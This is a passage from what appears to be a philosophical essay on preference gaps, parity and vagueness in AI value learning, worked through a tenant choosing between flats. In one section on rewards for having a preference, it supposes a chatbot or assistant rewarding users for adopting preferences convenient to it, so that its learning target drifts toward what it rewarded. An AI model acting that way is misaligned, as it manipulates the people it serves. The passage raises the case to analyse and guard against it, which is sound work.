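Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a learner that starts from preferences will miss what explains them. A preference only orders two options. Without knowing why someone holds it, a system is unlikely to extend it to new options in a way that person would endorse.

Suppose two tenants have the same admissible set of utility functions over the flats now on the market. One cares about location because her father is in a nearby hospital, and the other because she likes the cafés. If the hospital moves, the first tenant's ranking should change and the second's should not. The set does not help predict this, because it only restates the tenants' preferences. A supporter of the preference-based account could add the hospital to each option's description. But the description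 would have to cover everything that could ever matter to anyone, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of comparisons between entire histories of the universe would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations.

They propose to model human decisions in three stages instead. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as helpfulness or beauty. She then weighs those judgements against each other where she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides using the resulting ranking. They think reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off such standards. For systems with a wider scope, they would replace preferences as the target with norms for the system's social role, such as the standards of a good assistant. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes "thick models of value", which do not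 treat all preference relations as equally valid. For example, a value must have come from grappling with moral situations. This is meant to keep social pressure and arbitrary outside goals out of the target.

Wang replies that norms for a role can also conflict in ways that leave options incommensurable. One of his examples is the allocation of donated livers. Sharing organs over longer distances gives very sick patients more equal access across regions, but it also takes more time and puts the organ at greater risk. A system that allocates livers ought to save lives and treat regions fairly, and there may be no correct rate at which to trade one for the other. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies on data from the US transplant registry and could eliminate those that did worse than another policy on some measures and better on none. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers.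 *The Specification Trap* similarly argues that somebody still has to weigh a chatbot's written principles against each other in each case, and that there may be no correct weighting.

Wang also defends preferences on practical grounds, because data about them are plentiful and the alternatives depend more on experts, which makes them less democratic. His reply succeeds against anyone who hopes to avoid gaps by replacing preferences with norms as the target. It is weaker against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose second stage already allows for unranked options. It also doesn't answer their complaint about missing reasons, which a developer could address by learning the tenant's reasons and keeping the range of weights.

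### Why this range and not a slightly wider one?

Suppose someone claims that the tenant's range of weights runs from 0.4 to 0.61 rather than to 0.6. The two ranges imply different preferences in very few cases. With an upper end of 0.6, she prefers to give up a point of location for anything more than 1.5 points of space. With an upper end of 0.61, she needs more than about 1.56. If a landlord offers her 1.53 points, the first range implies that she prefers to accept, and the second that she is undecided.

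It is hard to say what fact about her would make either claim true. The theorem cannot supply one, because it assumes her preferences and derives the set from them. Her choices might vary from day to day at both rates. What she would prefer after reflection depends on how she reflects, including how long she thinks and whose arguments she hears, and a slightly stricter standard for what counts as good reflection could move the end of the range from 0.61 to 0.6. If her own preferences are supposed to settle that standard, they may have gaps there too.

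Thoma's reasoning makes the difficulty worse. If nothing in the tenant's attitudes favours 0.5 over 0.55, it would be surprising if something in them made the range end at exactly 0.6. She might have no attitude about the precise trade-off, or only a vague one, and neither would make the range end there. Peterson can at least name a psychological fact, the probability the tenant gives to her own choice, but that is a fact about what she expects to do, and an assistant could change it by reordering a list. A supporter of the preference-based account can either say that the end of the range is itself indeterminate or ask which preferences it would be permissible for her to have. On the second option, something other than her preferences helps to fix the target.

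## How would a fitting-attitude account specify the target?

On a fitting-attitude account, something is valuable if it is fitting to favour it, and one option is better than another if it is fitting to prefer it. A flat is better because its location, its size and the tenant's circumstances give her reason to prefer it, not because she prefers it. A supporter of this account can therefore say that the range of weights stops near 0.6 because a higher weight would give location more importance than it deserves in her situation, whatever she would conclude after a month of walking round the neighbourhood.

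Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, traces the fitting-attitude idea at least to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that to call one good better than another is to say that it is correct to prefer it for its own sake. The encyclopedia entry *Value, Fitting-Attitude Account of* (2013) explains that things can also merit favour for their effects, in which case their value is instrumental.

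The account covers only people familiar with the options, since nobody has to prefer the better of two flats she knows nothing about. It also requires the options to be compared in a particular respect. Rabinowicz discusses a hotel manager who gives a destitute family an ordinary room, although he thinks the presidential suite is better. The suite is better as accommodation, but as a shelter the ordinary room may be at least as good. An assistant comparing flats would likewise need a specified respect, such as how good they are as homes for this tenant or as investments.

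### Required and permissible preferences

Earlier supporters of the account took "fitting" to mean "required". In 2004 Joshua Gert pointed out that a preference can also be merely permissible. Two people who know flats A and B equally well, and assess them by the same standards, might prefer different flats without either making a mistake. Neither flat is better, because nobody is required to prefer either one. They aren't equally good either, because that would require everyone to be indifferent. Gert offered this as an explanation of parity.

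Joshua Gert modelled value comparisons by giving each option a range of numbers, from the weakest permissible preference for it to the strongest. One option is better than another if its lowest number is above the other's highest number.

Gert's rule gives the wrong result for the flats. Over the permissible weights, A scores from 3.6 to 4.4 and A+ scores from 3.8 to 4.7. Because the two ranges overlap, the rule implies that A+ is not better than A, even though A+ scores higher than A at every permissible weight.

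Rabinowicz proves that no other numbers would work either, once there are four options related like A, A+, B and B+, where B+ is B with slightly more space. Suppose the range for A+ lies wholly above the range for A, and the range for B+ wholly above the range for B. If A's highest number is at least as high as B's, then the range for A+ also lies wholly above the range for B, and the rule makes A+ better than B. If B's highest number is at least as high as A's, the rule makes B+ better than A. Either result is wrong, because the improvements are too small to make A+ better than B or B+ better than A.

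Under a weaker rule, one option is better than another if both ends of its range are higher. This correctly puts A+ above A, but it also wrongly puts A+ above B, whose scores run from 3.6 to 4.4, just as A's do. No rule that uses only these ranges could get both comparisons right, because A and B have the same range and A+ is better only than A. With different numbers, the weaker rule could work for the tenant's flats, but Rabinowicz describes six options, made from three good features in varying amounts, for which no ranges work.

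The ranges don't show which scores occur together. A+ scores 3.8 only at a weight of 0.4 and A scores 4.4 only at a weight of 0.6, but nobody can hold both weights at once.

### A class of permissible orderings

Rabinowicz therefore starts from whole rankings. He assumes a non-empty class K of permissible preference orderings over all the options. Each ordering must be transitive but may leave some pairs of options unranked. He then defines the relations between options by what the orderings in K have in common.

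| Relation | What the permissible orderings have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X is better than Y | All of them prefer X | A+ and A |
| X and Y are equally good | All of them are indifferent | A coin toss between A and B, and a flat scoring 4 for both location and space |
| X and Y are on a par | Some prefer X and others prefer Y | A and B |
| X and Y are incomparable | All of them have a gap between X and Y | A person and a state of affairs |

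If K contains one ordering for each weight from 0.4 to 0.6, the tenant's flats are never incomparable, because each ordering ranks every pair. Rabinowicz therefore allows gaps inside the permissible orderings, since without them he could not distinguish parity from incomparability.

Someone comparing two options might prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no preferential attitude at all. Each of these four attitudes may be permissible or not, and at least one must be. That gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between the options, most of which have no ordinary name. One of them holds between B and the flat with scores of 8 and 2, which beats B at every weight except 0.4, where they tie. It is permissible to prefer that flat or to be indifferent, but not to prefer B. Rabinowicz would say that the flat is at least as good as B, although it is neither better than B nor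 equally good.

The mathematics is close to that of the multi-utility theorem, but the direction of explanation is reversed. Here the permissible orderings determine what is better, rather than being different ways of making a vague word precise. In a later paper also called *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2011) explains that if some permissible orderings put A above B and others put B above A, it is definitely false that A is better and definitely true that they are on a par. So a learner that left A and B unranked would have learned something true about them, and there would be no missing ranking to find.

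### Can you prefer what you don't think is better?

If A and B are on a par, someone may permissibly prefer A while believing that A is no better. That sounds odd if preferring A involves judging it to be better. Rabinowicz, who credits this objection to Andrew Reisner and Sarah Stroud, cannot define preferring something as judging it to be better, because he has already defined "better" in terms of preference and the definitions would be circular. In 2008 he treated preferences as dispositions to choose, but he counted only choices based on weighing reasons, so someone who has to choose while still torn does not thereby acquire a preference. This restriction brings the objection back, since a person who finds the reasons for A stronger seems to think that A is better.

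One of his replies is that a tenant can settle on a weight of 0.58 and recognise that 0.45 would have been just as justified. The reasons for A are stronger at 0.58, but she can deny that A is better because she knows that the weight is optional.

Rabinowicz (2012) gives a more radical reply with the revised model in *Value Relations Revisited*. The tenant favours each flat separately to some degree, and she prefers A to B if she favours A more, so her preference is no longer an attitude to the pair. She need not compare the flats, and so need not judge either to be better. K now consists of the orderings that result from permissible combinations of degrees. The degrees don't have to be numbers, and some may be impossible to compare, for instance when one thing calls for liking and another for admiration. Rabinowicz gives the example of Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa, who deserve very different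 kinds of admiration.

The revision also makes preference transitive by definition, since "greater than" is transitive. But Rabinowicz deliberately gives up the essential link between preference and choice, partly because people can favour things they could never choose, such as composers. This is a problem for value learning, because the further a preference is from a disposition to choose, the less an AI can learn about it from a record of choices.

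Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements Objection*, argues that none of Rabinowicz's replies succeeds. He repairs the analysis by defining parity in terms of opposite preferences that are only relatively permissible, rather than permissible without qualification. He defends this definition by distinguishing sufficient from decisive reason for a preference. In the tenant's case, preferring A might be permissible relative to a weight of 0.58 and preferring B relative to a weight of 0.45, with neither permissible without qualification. If something like this is right, a learner that stores "she preferred A" without the weighting behind it loses what made the preference permissible.

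### Nearly better

Parity covers very different cases. A+ ranks higher than B at weights above about 0.47, or roughly 65% of the permissible range. Another flat might rank higher than B across 99% of the range and still be only on a par with it. *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2022) captures such differences by adding degrees to the model, so that an option can be more or less close to being better than another. Roughly speaking, it is almost better if nearly all the permissible orderings rank it higher.

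Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that "almost better" is not transitive, which is a problem for a developer who treats it as good enough to act on. Suppose there are 100 flats and 100 permissible orderings. The first ranks the flats from 1 to 100, the second starts at flat 2 and puts flat 1 last, the third starts at flat 3 and puts flats 1 and 2 last, and so on. Then 99 of the 100 orderings rank flat 1 above flat 2, 99 rank flat 2 above flat 3, and so on, but 99 also rank flat 100 above flat 1. An assistant that always moved the tenant to an almost better flat would move her in a circle.

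Hájek and Rabinowicz use this idea in population ethics. Derek Parfit described a sequence of apparent improvements that leads from a population of excellent lives to a far larger one of lives barely worth living. If some steps are only almost better, the last population need not be better than the first. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) accepts that introducing degrees is progress, but argues that using them to avoid Parfit's conclusion has serious drawbacks, partly because a similar argument reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions.

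To use the degrees, a learner also needs a way of measuring K. The figure of 65% assumes that equal lengths of the weight range count equally, but the class of orderings alone does not justify that assumption.

### Chang's view of parity

Ruth Chang introduced parity but does not accept Gert's and Rabinowicz's analysis of it. She argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that parity is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good, and in *Parity* (2016) she calls it basic. She argues by elimination, using hard cases in which each option is better in some respects. She tries to show that the small-improvement test rules out the three usual relations, and that these are not cases of ignorance, vagueness or incomparability.

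Chang uses a chain of small changes to rule out incomparability. The chain starts with a flat that scores 2 for both location and space, which is clearly worse than A and therefore comparable with it. The flat then gains space a little at a time until it is B. If no small improvement in a single respect can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then A and B are comparable too. Rabinowicz notes that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The flat might start out clearly comparable with A, pass through borderline cases, and end up clearly not comparable. Chang replies that parity is not a kind of vagueness, but the chain by itself doesn't establish that.

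Others deny that parity is basic. According to Rabinowicz, Erik Carlson defines it using only "better". The two definitions give different results for small sets of options. If A and B were the only flats and neither was better, they could not be on a par under Carlson's definition, but they could be under Rabinowicz's if preferring A and preferring B were both permissible.

This dispute may matter less to a developer than to a philosopher. If Chang is right, parity could explain why it is permissible to prefer either flat, and K would still be a correct list of permissible preferences. It does create a difficulty for anyone who asks people what is permissible, because Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), distinguishes three senses of "rationally permissible", and respondents may not all have the same one in mind. (Her proposals for the design of AI systems belong with the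 question of how to act on an unranked pair.)

### Two tenants on whom the accounts disagree

Suppose a tenant firmly gives location a weight of 0.58. Her preferences have no gap, and she prefers A to B, but her circumstances would justify any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 equally well. A is better for her on a preference-based account, but a fitting-attitude account implies that A and B are on a par and that her preference for A is permissible.

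The assistant should rent A on either account, since there is no reason to override a permissible preference. On a fitting-attitude account, though, it should learn the whole permissible range and record separately that this tenant has settled on 0.58. If it stored only the 0.58, as the truth about how much location matters, it would recommend A to the next tenant in the same circumstances and treat her as mistaken if she wanted B. It would also treat the first tenant as mistaken if she later moved to 0.45. If it stored only the range, it would have no grounds for renting the first tenant A rather than B.

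Suppose a tenant has to reach a clinic three times a week, and this makes any weight on location below 0.4 too low, so the permissible range is again 0.4 to 0.6. Her own attitudes leave open every weight from 0.3 to 0.6. She knows both flats well but cannot decide between B and the flat with scores of 9 and 2, because B wins at weights below about 0.36. Every permissible weight favours the other flat, so on a fitting-attitude account she ought to prefer it, and her lack of a preference is a mistake. A preference-based account that uses her actual preferences leaves the pair unranked. An idealised version would agree with the fitting-attitude account if and only if thinking about the clinic would make her drop the low weights.

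Here a learner should aim at the ranking that her reasons require, and put the well-placed flat above B. This doesn't override any preference of hers, because she has none between the two. But the assistant could easily be wrong about what her illness requires, and she probably knows more about those journeys than it does. So it should recommend the flat and mention the clinic, and choose for her only if she leaves the decision to it. If she firmly preferred B, the case would be much harder, because the assistant would be setting its view of her reasons against her own.

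### Asking which preferences are permissible

All this assumes a learner can find out which preferences are permissible. A person's choice may not show that she has a preference, let alone a permissible one.

Observing more people's choices would not settle whether A is better either. If 60% of tenants choose A and 40% choose B, both preferences may be permissible, or the 40% may be making a mistake. If everyone chooses A, A may be better, or preferring B may also be permissible and tenants may avoid B only because its district is unfashionable.

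Goodman (2021) concludes in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system cannot always learn a person's values by learning a reward function, because no such function can represent parity. This is a good objection to learning a single function, but it does not rule out learning a class of orderings, which can represent parity.

To learn the class, a developer could ask people which preferences are reasonable instead of which ones they hold. Four yes-or-no questions would ask whether somebody in this tenant's position, who knew both flats, could reasonably prefer A, prefer B, be indifferent, or have no attitude either way. The answers would place the pair in one of Rabinowicz's fifteen types. These answers are judgements about norms, though, and annotators may disagree or be wrong. Someone who strongly prefers A may say that preferring B is unreasonable when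 she only means that she would never do it herself.

Even with perfect answers, a learner that asked only about pairs could not distinguish some targets. Rabinowicz gives two classes of orderings of three options that both permit either preference between every pair but differ in which preferences may go together. For example, it might be permissible to prefer Claude Monet to Piet Mondrian or the reverse, and likewise for Paul Cézanne and Mondrian. But because Monet and Cézanne are so similar, anyone who prefers Monet to Mondrian might be required to prefer Cézanne to Mondrian. There are 29 ways to order three options if ties and gaps are allowed (Rabinowicz gives 28, which is one too few), and so 2²⁹ − 1, or about 537 million, possible relations among them, too many for a learner to find the right one by asking about each.

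Weights make the problem manageable. If permissible orderings differ only in the weight on location, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer A+ to B, and the learner needs to find only the two ends of the range of weights. But the developer then has to make part of the normative judgement before any data arrive, by deciding that location and space are the considerations that matter and that a simple weighting combines them correctly.

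### Rewards for having a preference

Suppose a landlord will pay £1,000 to anyone who sincerely prefers his flat, B, to A. The tenant now has a good reason to prefer B, but B is no better than it was. If "better" meant only "there is most reason to prefer it", the offer would make B better. Philosophers call this the *wrong-kind-of-reason problem*. Moral reasons can cause it too. Rabinowicz remarks that we might be morally required to love our neighbours even if they are not lovable.

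The usual answer is to count only reasons that come from the object and to ignore reasons that come from the attitude. A lower rent counts because it is a feature of the flat and benefits whoever lives there, but a payment for preferring the flat doesn't. Rabinowicz accepts this answer but adds that the line is hard to draw precisely, and he sets the problem aside when he builds his model. One difficulty is that B now earns £1,000 for anyone who prefers it, which looks like a feature of the flat.

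An AI system could be in the landlord's position with a very large number of people. A chatbot could be warmer to users who say that they like its suggestions, or an assistant could give faster service to tenants who come to prefer the flats that are easiest for it to rent out. Each user would have a real reason to acquire the preference. If a learner aimed at actual preferences, its target would then move towards whatever it rewarded. A learner that aimed at fitting preferences should be unaffected, which is an advantage of the account, but only if the learner separates the two kinds of reason. If annotators report only what people have most reason to prefer, their answers will reflect the reward, and the system will have changed its own target.

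A developer could guard against the simplest cases by asking whether the reason would remain if nobody rewarded the preference. The tenant's reason to prefer B disappears without the landlord's payment, so it does not count, whereas a lower rent gives her a reason whether or not anyone knows or cares what she prefers. The test is less helpful when the preference itself produces the benefit, without anyone rewarding it. Suppose the tenant would be happier in B only if she preferred it, because she would then stop thinking about the flat she had turned down. Her happiness would be part of what living in B is like, but also an effect of preferring B. An assistant that talked her into the preference could cite that happiness as evidence that B was the better flat.

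## Can it be indeterminate where a preference gap begins?

Neither the tenant's attitudes nor the reasons that bear on her choice seem to fix exactly where her range of weights begins and ends. But if the ends of a gap are vague, the gap itself may be only vagueness in the word "better".

The philosopher John Broome defends this view in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997). He takes a series of options, ordered from best to worst, and compares each with one standard outside the series. In one example, the standard is an adventurous career, and the series consists of secure careers that differ only in income. The best-paid secure careers are better than the adventurous one, the worst-paid are worse, and there may be a zone of indeterminacy in between. In the tenant's case, the standard can be B, and the series can be flats that all score 2 for space and differ only in their location score.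 The zone then runs from a location score of about 4.7 to one of 8.

Indeterminacy in the zone is *hard* if it is false that the flat is better than B, false that B is better, and false that they are equally good. It is *soft* if these claims are neither true nor false, as when someone is a borderline case of baldness. Raz's incomparability and Chang's parity are both forms of hard indeterminacy. Broome thinks gaps are soft.

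### The collapsing principle

Suppose the zone is hard. Its upper edge should then be blurred, since it is difficult to believe that one flat is definitely not better than B while another with a very slightly better location definitely is. For a flat in the blurred area, it is false that B is better, because that is false throughout the hard zone and above it. But it is neither true nor false that the flat is better than B.

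Broome now applies his *collapsing principle*: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. So the flat is better than B, and was not in a blur after all. The same reasoning works for every other flat near either edge, so a hard zone must have sharp edges. Broome finds this implausible because nobody could detect such edges, and he concludes that the zone is soft throughout.

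Broome supports the principle with a story about Canberra, where each new suburb is named after the greatest Australian who does not have one yet. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye. It is false that Wye is greater than Exe, but it is not false that Exe is greater than Wye. Exe should then clearly get the suburb. He thinks this could not be so clear unless Exe were the greater.

A range of weights fits his view well. Supervaluationism, the most widely held theory of vagueness, counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is one way of making "better" precise. At every weight A is better, B is better or they tie, so it is true that one of these three things holds, although none of the three is true by itself. On Rabinowicz's analysis, the same weights make it plainly false that A is better. A learner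 could store the same range on either view, so the dispute is about what the range means.

### Counterexamples

Erik Carlson argued against the collapsing principle with a case that *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011) quotes and tries to answer. Alf and Beth are equal in every respect that clearly makes someone a good philosopher, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts. If so, it is neither true nor false that Alf is the better philosopher, and plainly false that Beth is. The principle wrongly implies that Alf is better. The tenant's preference between two flats that differ only in their view could be indeterminate in the same way, if nothing settles whether she cares about views.

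In *Vague Comparisons*, Constantinescu (2016) limits the principle to comparisons whose criteria are definite. He also offers a test for vagueness that belongs to the comparison itself. Suppose one person scores 97 for numerical and 52 for verbal ability, while another scores 75 for both. If we stipulate that a person is intelligent if and only if they score at least 51 on each test, both people count as intelligent, but it is still unclear which is more intelligent. He thinks the vagueness about Alf and Beth, by contrast, would disappear once somebody settled what makes a philosopher good. The test may not separate the cases so neatly, though, because a sharp line between good philosophers and the rest could put both Alf and Beth among the good ones and still leave open whether rhetorical skill makes Alf better.

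In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome has since given up the claim that the principle always holds. Luke Elson persuaded him with the example of a traveller who prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and otherwise does not care about size. France is borderline large and Ireland is not. The principle implies that France is definitely the better destination, but under a precise definition of "large" that excludes France, the two are equally good.

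Broome regards this case as highly contrived, but the tenant's flats include a simpler one. The flat with scores of 8 and 2 beats B except at 0.4, where they tie. It is false that B is better and not false that this flat is better, but because of the tie, it isn't true that this flat is better. A weaker principle, from Carlson and from Andersson and Herlitz, implies only that such a flat is better than B or equally good, which is correct here. This principle would still rule out hard gaps, but Broome sees no independent reason to accept it.

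He now relies more on two other arguments. One is that a flat seems to come closer to being better than B as its location improves. Vagueness explains this easily. A flat with a location score of 5 beats B at weights above 0.57, and a flat with a score of 7 beats B at all those weights and some lower ones. In a hard zone, the claim that the flat is better than B would be equally false for both flats. But this is weak evidence for vagueness, because Hájek and Rabinowicz get similar degrees from permissible orderings without vagueness.

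His other argument concerns a pair of choices. Suppose the tenant chooses A over B+ on Monday, then gives up A for B on Tuesday. She ends up with B when she could have had B+. At every admissible weight, B+ beats A or A beats B, so at least one of her choices was wrong. On the vagueness view, she has therefore definitely made a mistake, even though neither choice was definitely wrong.

### Chang's reply

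Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, draws the opposite conclusion from this kind of example. She thinks that people may rationally change the direction of their lives at some cost, and that hard choices are what give them the freedom to do so. A theory that always finds a mistake in such a sequence would then be wrong about hard choices. (Whether such sequences can drain an agent of everything it has is a separate issue.)

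She also argues that stipulation resolves vagueness but not hard cases. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and nothing remains to be settled. But if someone torn between investment banking and interior design declares that banking is better, how the careers compare is still an open question.

Constantinescu answered an earlier version of this argument by pointing out that high stakes can make a vague question seem substantive. In 1991 the British tax authorities challenged the classification of Jaffa Cakes as cakes, because chocolate-covered biscuits were taxed and cakes were not. Nobody in court thought the matter arbitrary, but the question was as vague as ever. Chang replies to such explanations with a case in which little is at stake. A teacher who compares two very different finger paintings and arbitrarily declares Timmy's more beautiful than Tommy's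 still hasn't settled which is more beautiful.

Chang also doubts that Broome's ordered series is always available. A small change to an option can make a new consideration relevant or spoil the option as a whole. A slightly larger living room might fit a piano, and then the comparison is no longer only about location and space.

Even if Broome is right, the problem of where a gap begins remains. He admits that a soft zone has a sharp edge between flats for which "this is better than B" is true and flats for which it is not true. He finds this hard to believe, but recommends soft indeterminacy as the less bad of two options. Supporters of parity face the same problem. Elson argues that "comparable with" is vague, so Chang's chain of small changes is most plausibly a version of the paradox of the heap. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, argues that vagueness does not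 rule out hard gaps, and shows how to add vagueness to his model of permissible orderings.

### A flat near the edge

A flat scoring 7.8 for location and 2 for space beats B at every weight above about 0.408. If the tenant's range starts at 0.40, this flat and B are unranked, but if it starts at 0.41, the flat is determinately better. Nothing about her favours either starting point, so it is indeterminate whether she has a gap here, which is known as *higher-order indeterminacy*.

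The system could represent this indeterminacy with a set of admissible sets of weights, storing every range that starts between 0.38 and 0.42 and ends between 0.58 and 0.62. The flat with scores of 9 and 2 is determinately better than B because it scores higher at every weight above 0.36, which covers all of these ranges. A and B are unranked on all of them. The flat with scores of 7.8 and 2 is better than B on some ranges and unranked on others, so the system can mark that pair as borderline. Rabinowicz's model could take this form if it were vague which orderings are permissible.

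Graded membership replaces the sharp edge with a gradual change. Weights from 0.42 to 0.58 might have a membership of 1, with membership falling steadily to 0 at 0.38 and 0.62. The system calculates the degree to which a flat is better than B by finding the highest membership of any weight at which the flat fails to beat B, then subtracting it from 1. The (7.8, 2) flat fails at weights up to 0.408, which has a membership of about 0.70, so it is better than B to degree 0.30. The (9, 2) flat is better than B to degree 1, and A is better than B to degree 0.

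These numbers conflict with a more general version of Broome's collapsing principle, under which X is better than Y whenever "X is better than Y" is truer than "Y is better than X". It is true to degree 0.30 that the (7.8, 2) flat is better than B, and true to degree 0 that B is better than that flat, so the principle would make the flat simply better. Broome avoids this result by denying that degrees of truth can always be compared, which rules out using a single scale from 0 to 1.

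A developer could also stipulate that the range starts at 0.40, much as the law stipulates an age of majority. This is easy to build and check. Chang's point about stipulation applies, because moving the start to 0.41 would not make the flat better for the tenant. The boundary would be a rule about how the system behaves, and the developer could place it by considering which errors would do more harm.

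### Wider sets for higher stakes

The remaining option is a series of nested sets. Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, starts from the idea that a more important decision requires more confidence in the preferences behind it. He orders the possible rankings of the options by how implausible the person finds each one as an account of her own preferences. The least implausible rankings form the smallest set, and each larger set adds more implausible ones.

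Hill then uses a function called the cautiousness coefficient to assign one of these sets to each level of importance, with wider sets for higher levels. The person chooses an option only if every ranking in the set places it at least as high as every alternative. If no option meets this test, she defers the decision. A wider set contains more rankings that could disagree, so she defers more often as the stakes rise.

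| Decision | Weights in use | A+ or B | (7.8, 2) or B | (9, 2) or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weekend's stay | 0.48 to 0.52 | A+ | (7.8, 2) | (9, 2) |
| A six-month let | 0.42 to 0.58 | Defer | (7.8, 2) | (9, 2) |
| A five-year lease | 0.38 to 0.62 | Defer | Defer | (9, 2) |
| A purchase | 0.34 to 0.66 | Defer | Defer | Defer |

The assistant defers between A and B at every level. Higher stakes can turn a choice into a deferral, but they never make it switch from one flat to the other, because any option it could choose at high stakes also passes at lower ones. If the assistant can't defer, Hill's rule is to choose the option that passes on the widest possible set. An assistant that had to buy either A+ or B would use the weights from 0.48 to 0.52 and buy A+.

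For Hill, a person facing a moral dilemma may defer the decision because she is not confident enough to act now, even if she expects her advisers to be no help. That reason only partly carries over to an assistant. The assistant may be right to hand the decision back to the tenant because the choice belongs to her, but if she has no preference either, she will still have to settle it somehow.

The stakes affect the range because they change how much harm the assistant could do by acting on a preference the tenant doesn't have, even though location matters no more or less to her when a flat is for sale. The assistant can reasonably ignore a doubtful weight such as 0.39 when it books a weekend and take it into account when it buys her a home.

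A tenant can have low confidence without having a preference gap, because the tenant may have an exact weight and be unsure what it is. Hill's model does not separate the two cases, but he notes that the same structure could represent degrees of truth in Broome's theory or degrees of permissibility in Rabinowicz's. The model also needs someone to supply the importance of each decision, and an assistant that rated its own decisions as unimportant would rarely defer.

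### Does one marginal weight have too much influence?

Recent debates about how to do good under deep uncertainty have raised the objection that any rule requiring unanimity can change its verdict abruptly when the range of weights changes slightly. If the tenant's range starts at 0.41 instead of 0.40, the (7.8, 2) flat goes from unranked to determinately better. The ranking fails only for weights at the edge of the original range, where the case for including them is weakest, yet those weights are enough to leave the flat unranked. Critics conclude that a better rule would respond gradually when the boundary moves.

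One candidate rule compares the midpoints of the options' score ranges. For weights from 0.40 to 0.60, the (7.8, 2) flat scores between 4.32 and 5.48, with a midpoint of 4.90, while B has a midpoint of 4.00. If the range starts at 0.41, the lead grows only from 0.90 to about 0.95. A flat's score changes linearly with the weight, so its midpoint is its score at the middle weight, and the rule amounts to fixing *w* at 0.5. It therefore avoids the jump only by eliminating the preference gap. It also requires scores at different weights to share a common scale, which the tenant's preferences do not establish.

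Ranking options by their midpoints has another drawback when the admissible functions are less regular: adding the same benefit to both options can reverse their order. Suppose three functions give option X scores of 4, 0 and 0, and option Y scores of 1, 1 and 1. The midpoint of X's range is 2 and that of Y's is 1, so X ranks higher. If both options also come with the same parking space, worth 4 on the second function and nothing on the others, X scores 4, 4 and 0, with a midpoint of 2, while Y scores 1, 5 and 1, with a midpoint of 3, so Y now ranks higher.

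Defenders of unanimity deny that the jump is a defect. If each function in the set is one permissible way to complete the tenant's preferences, none counts for less than another, and a rule that discounts the outermost ones relies on information the set doesn't contain. Critics answer that we can tell plausible weights from implausible ones, so it would be surprising if plausibility came in only two grades. This answer is convincing for weights like 0.39, whose status is doubtful, but it doesn't show that 0.45 should count for less than 0.5. A developer could therefore grade the edges of the range without grading its middle, as the sloping membership function does.

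One compromise is to treat "determinately better" as itself vague. Some pairs of flats are then borderline, so there is no sudden change from unranked to better. But a system that either books a flat or doesn't would still need a point at which it starts to book.

### Each model has edges of its own

The set of admissible sets has the same problem. Its ranges start anywhere from 0.38 to 0.42, but nothing about the tenant makes 0.38 the exact limit. A flat with scores of 8.5 and 2 beats B at weights above about 0.381. If some admissible range starts at 0.380, it is a borderline case of being better than B. If the earliest start is 0.382, it is determinately better. A further layer of sets could represent this doubt, but it would have exact limits too.

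Hill's model has more edges than a single range because each nested set has its own, and a small shift near any of them still turns a choice into a deferral. Graded membership makes the change in degree less abrupt, but a small shift can still change what the system recommends. If the whole lower slope moves up by 0.01, the degree to which the (7.8, 2) flat is better than B rises from 0.30 to about 0.55, whereas a sharp boundary could have taken it from 0 to 1. If the system recommends any flat with a degree above 0.5, that shift changes its recommendation.

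Broome suggests that the vagueness never ends, so that it can be vague which of two statements is truer, vague which of two statements about *that* is truer, and so on. This may well be correct as a theory of vagueness, but a developer has to stop adding layers somewhere, and the last layer will be exact.

The regress is a serious objection to the claim that a model describes the tenant's preferences perfectly, but a much weaker one to a developer who wants a model good enough to act on. A map that gives a coastline a definite length can guide a ship, even though the real coast has no exact length. Adding a layer is worthwhile if it leads to better decisions, for instance by making the assistant more careful with a purchase than with a weekend's stay. If the layer just replaces 0.40 with several other exact numbers and doesn't improve decisions, it makes the boundary harder to inspect for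 no benefit.

### When the extra structure matters

Higher-order structure changes nothing if the system treats borderline pairs exactly like unranked ones. If a flat must beat B at every weight in every range, it must beat B at every weight from 0.38 to 0.62, so using that single wider range would give the same results. The structure also doesn't affect pairs far from the edges. For example, the (9, 2) flat beats B, and A and B remain unranked, wherever the range starts between 0.38 and 0.42.

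The structure is useful when the system can respond in more than two ways. An assistant could book the (9, 2) flat, recommend the (7.8, 2) flat while mentioning that B is bigger, and show the tenant A and B without a recommendation. The structure can also help the assistant decide what to ask. The assistant would learn little about where the range begins by asking about A and B, but it can test the doubtful weights directly by asking the tenant to compare B with flats that score between 7.5 and 8.5 for location.

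How often edge cases arise depends on where the options come from. An assistant that compares a few flats may never encounter one. A system that searches thousands of listings for flats that only just count as better than B will find many, and the exact position of the boundary will then determine what it does. For her own search, the tenant would probably need only two ranges, a narrow one for decisions she can easily reverse and a wide one for the rest.

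## Is uncertainty over sharp reward functions enough?

Ranges, nested sets and membership functions may be more than an assistant needs. The standard approach in value learning already represents uncertainty about what someone wants by spreading probability over sharp reward functions. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each weight the tenant might have. When she answers a question, it multiplies each weight's probability by how likely that answer would be if the weight were correct, then rescales the results to add up to one. It recommends the flat with the highest expected score. The robot in an assistance game can learn the same way.

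Expected scores rank every pair of flats, so this learner always has a recommendation. It can also judge whether a question is worth the tenant's time by comparing the results it expects with and without the answer. If it could also handle gaps in the tenant's preferences, developers would not need admissible sets.

### Reasons to want a sharp target
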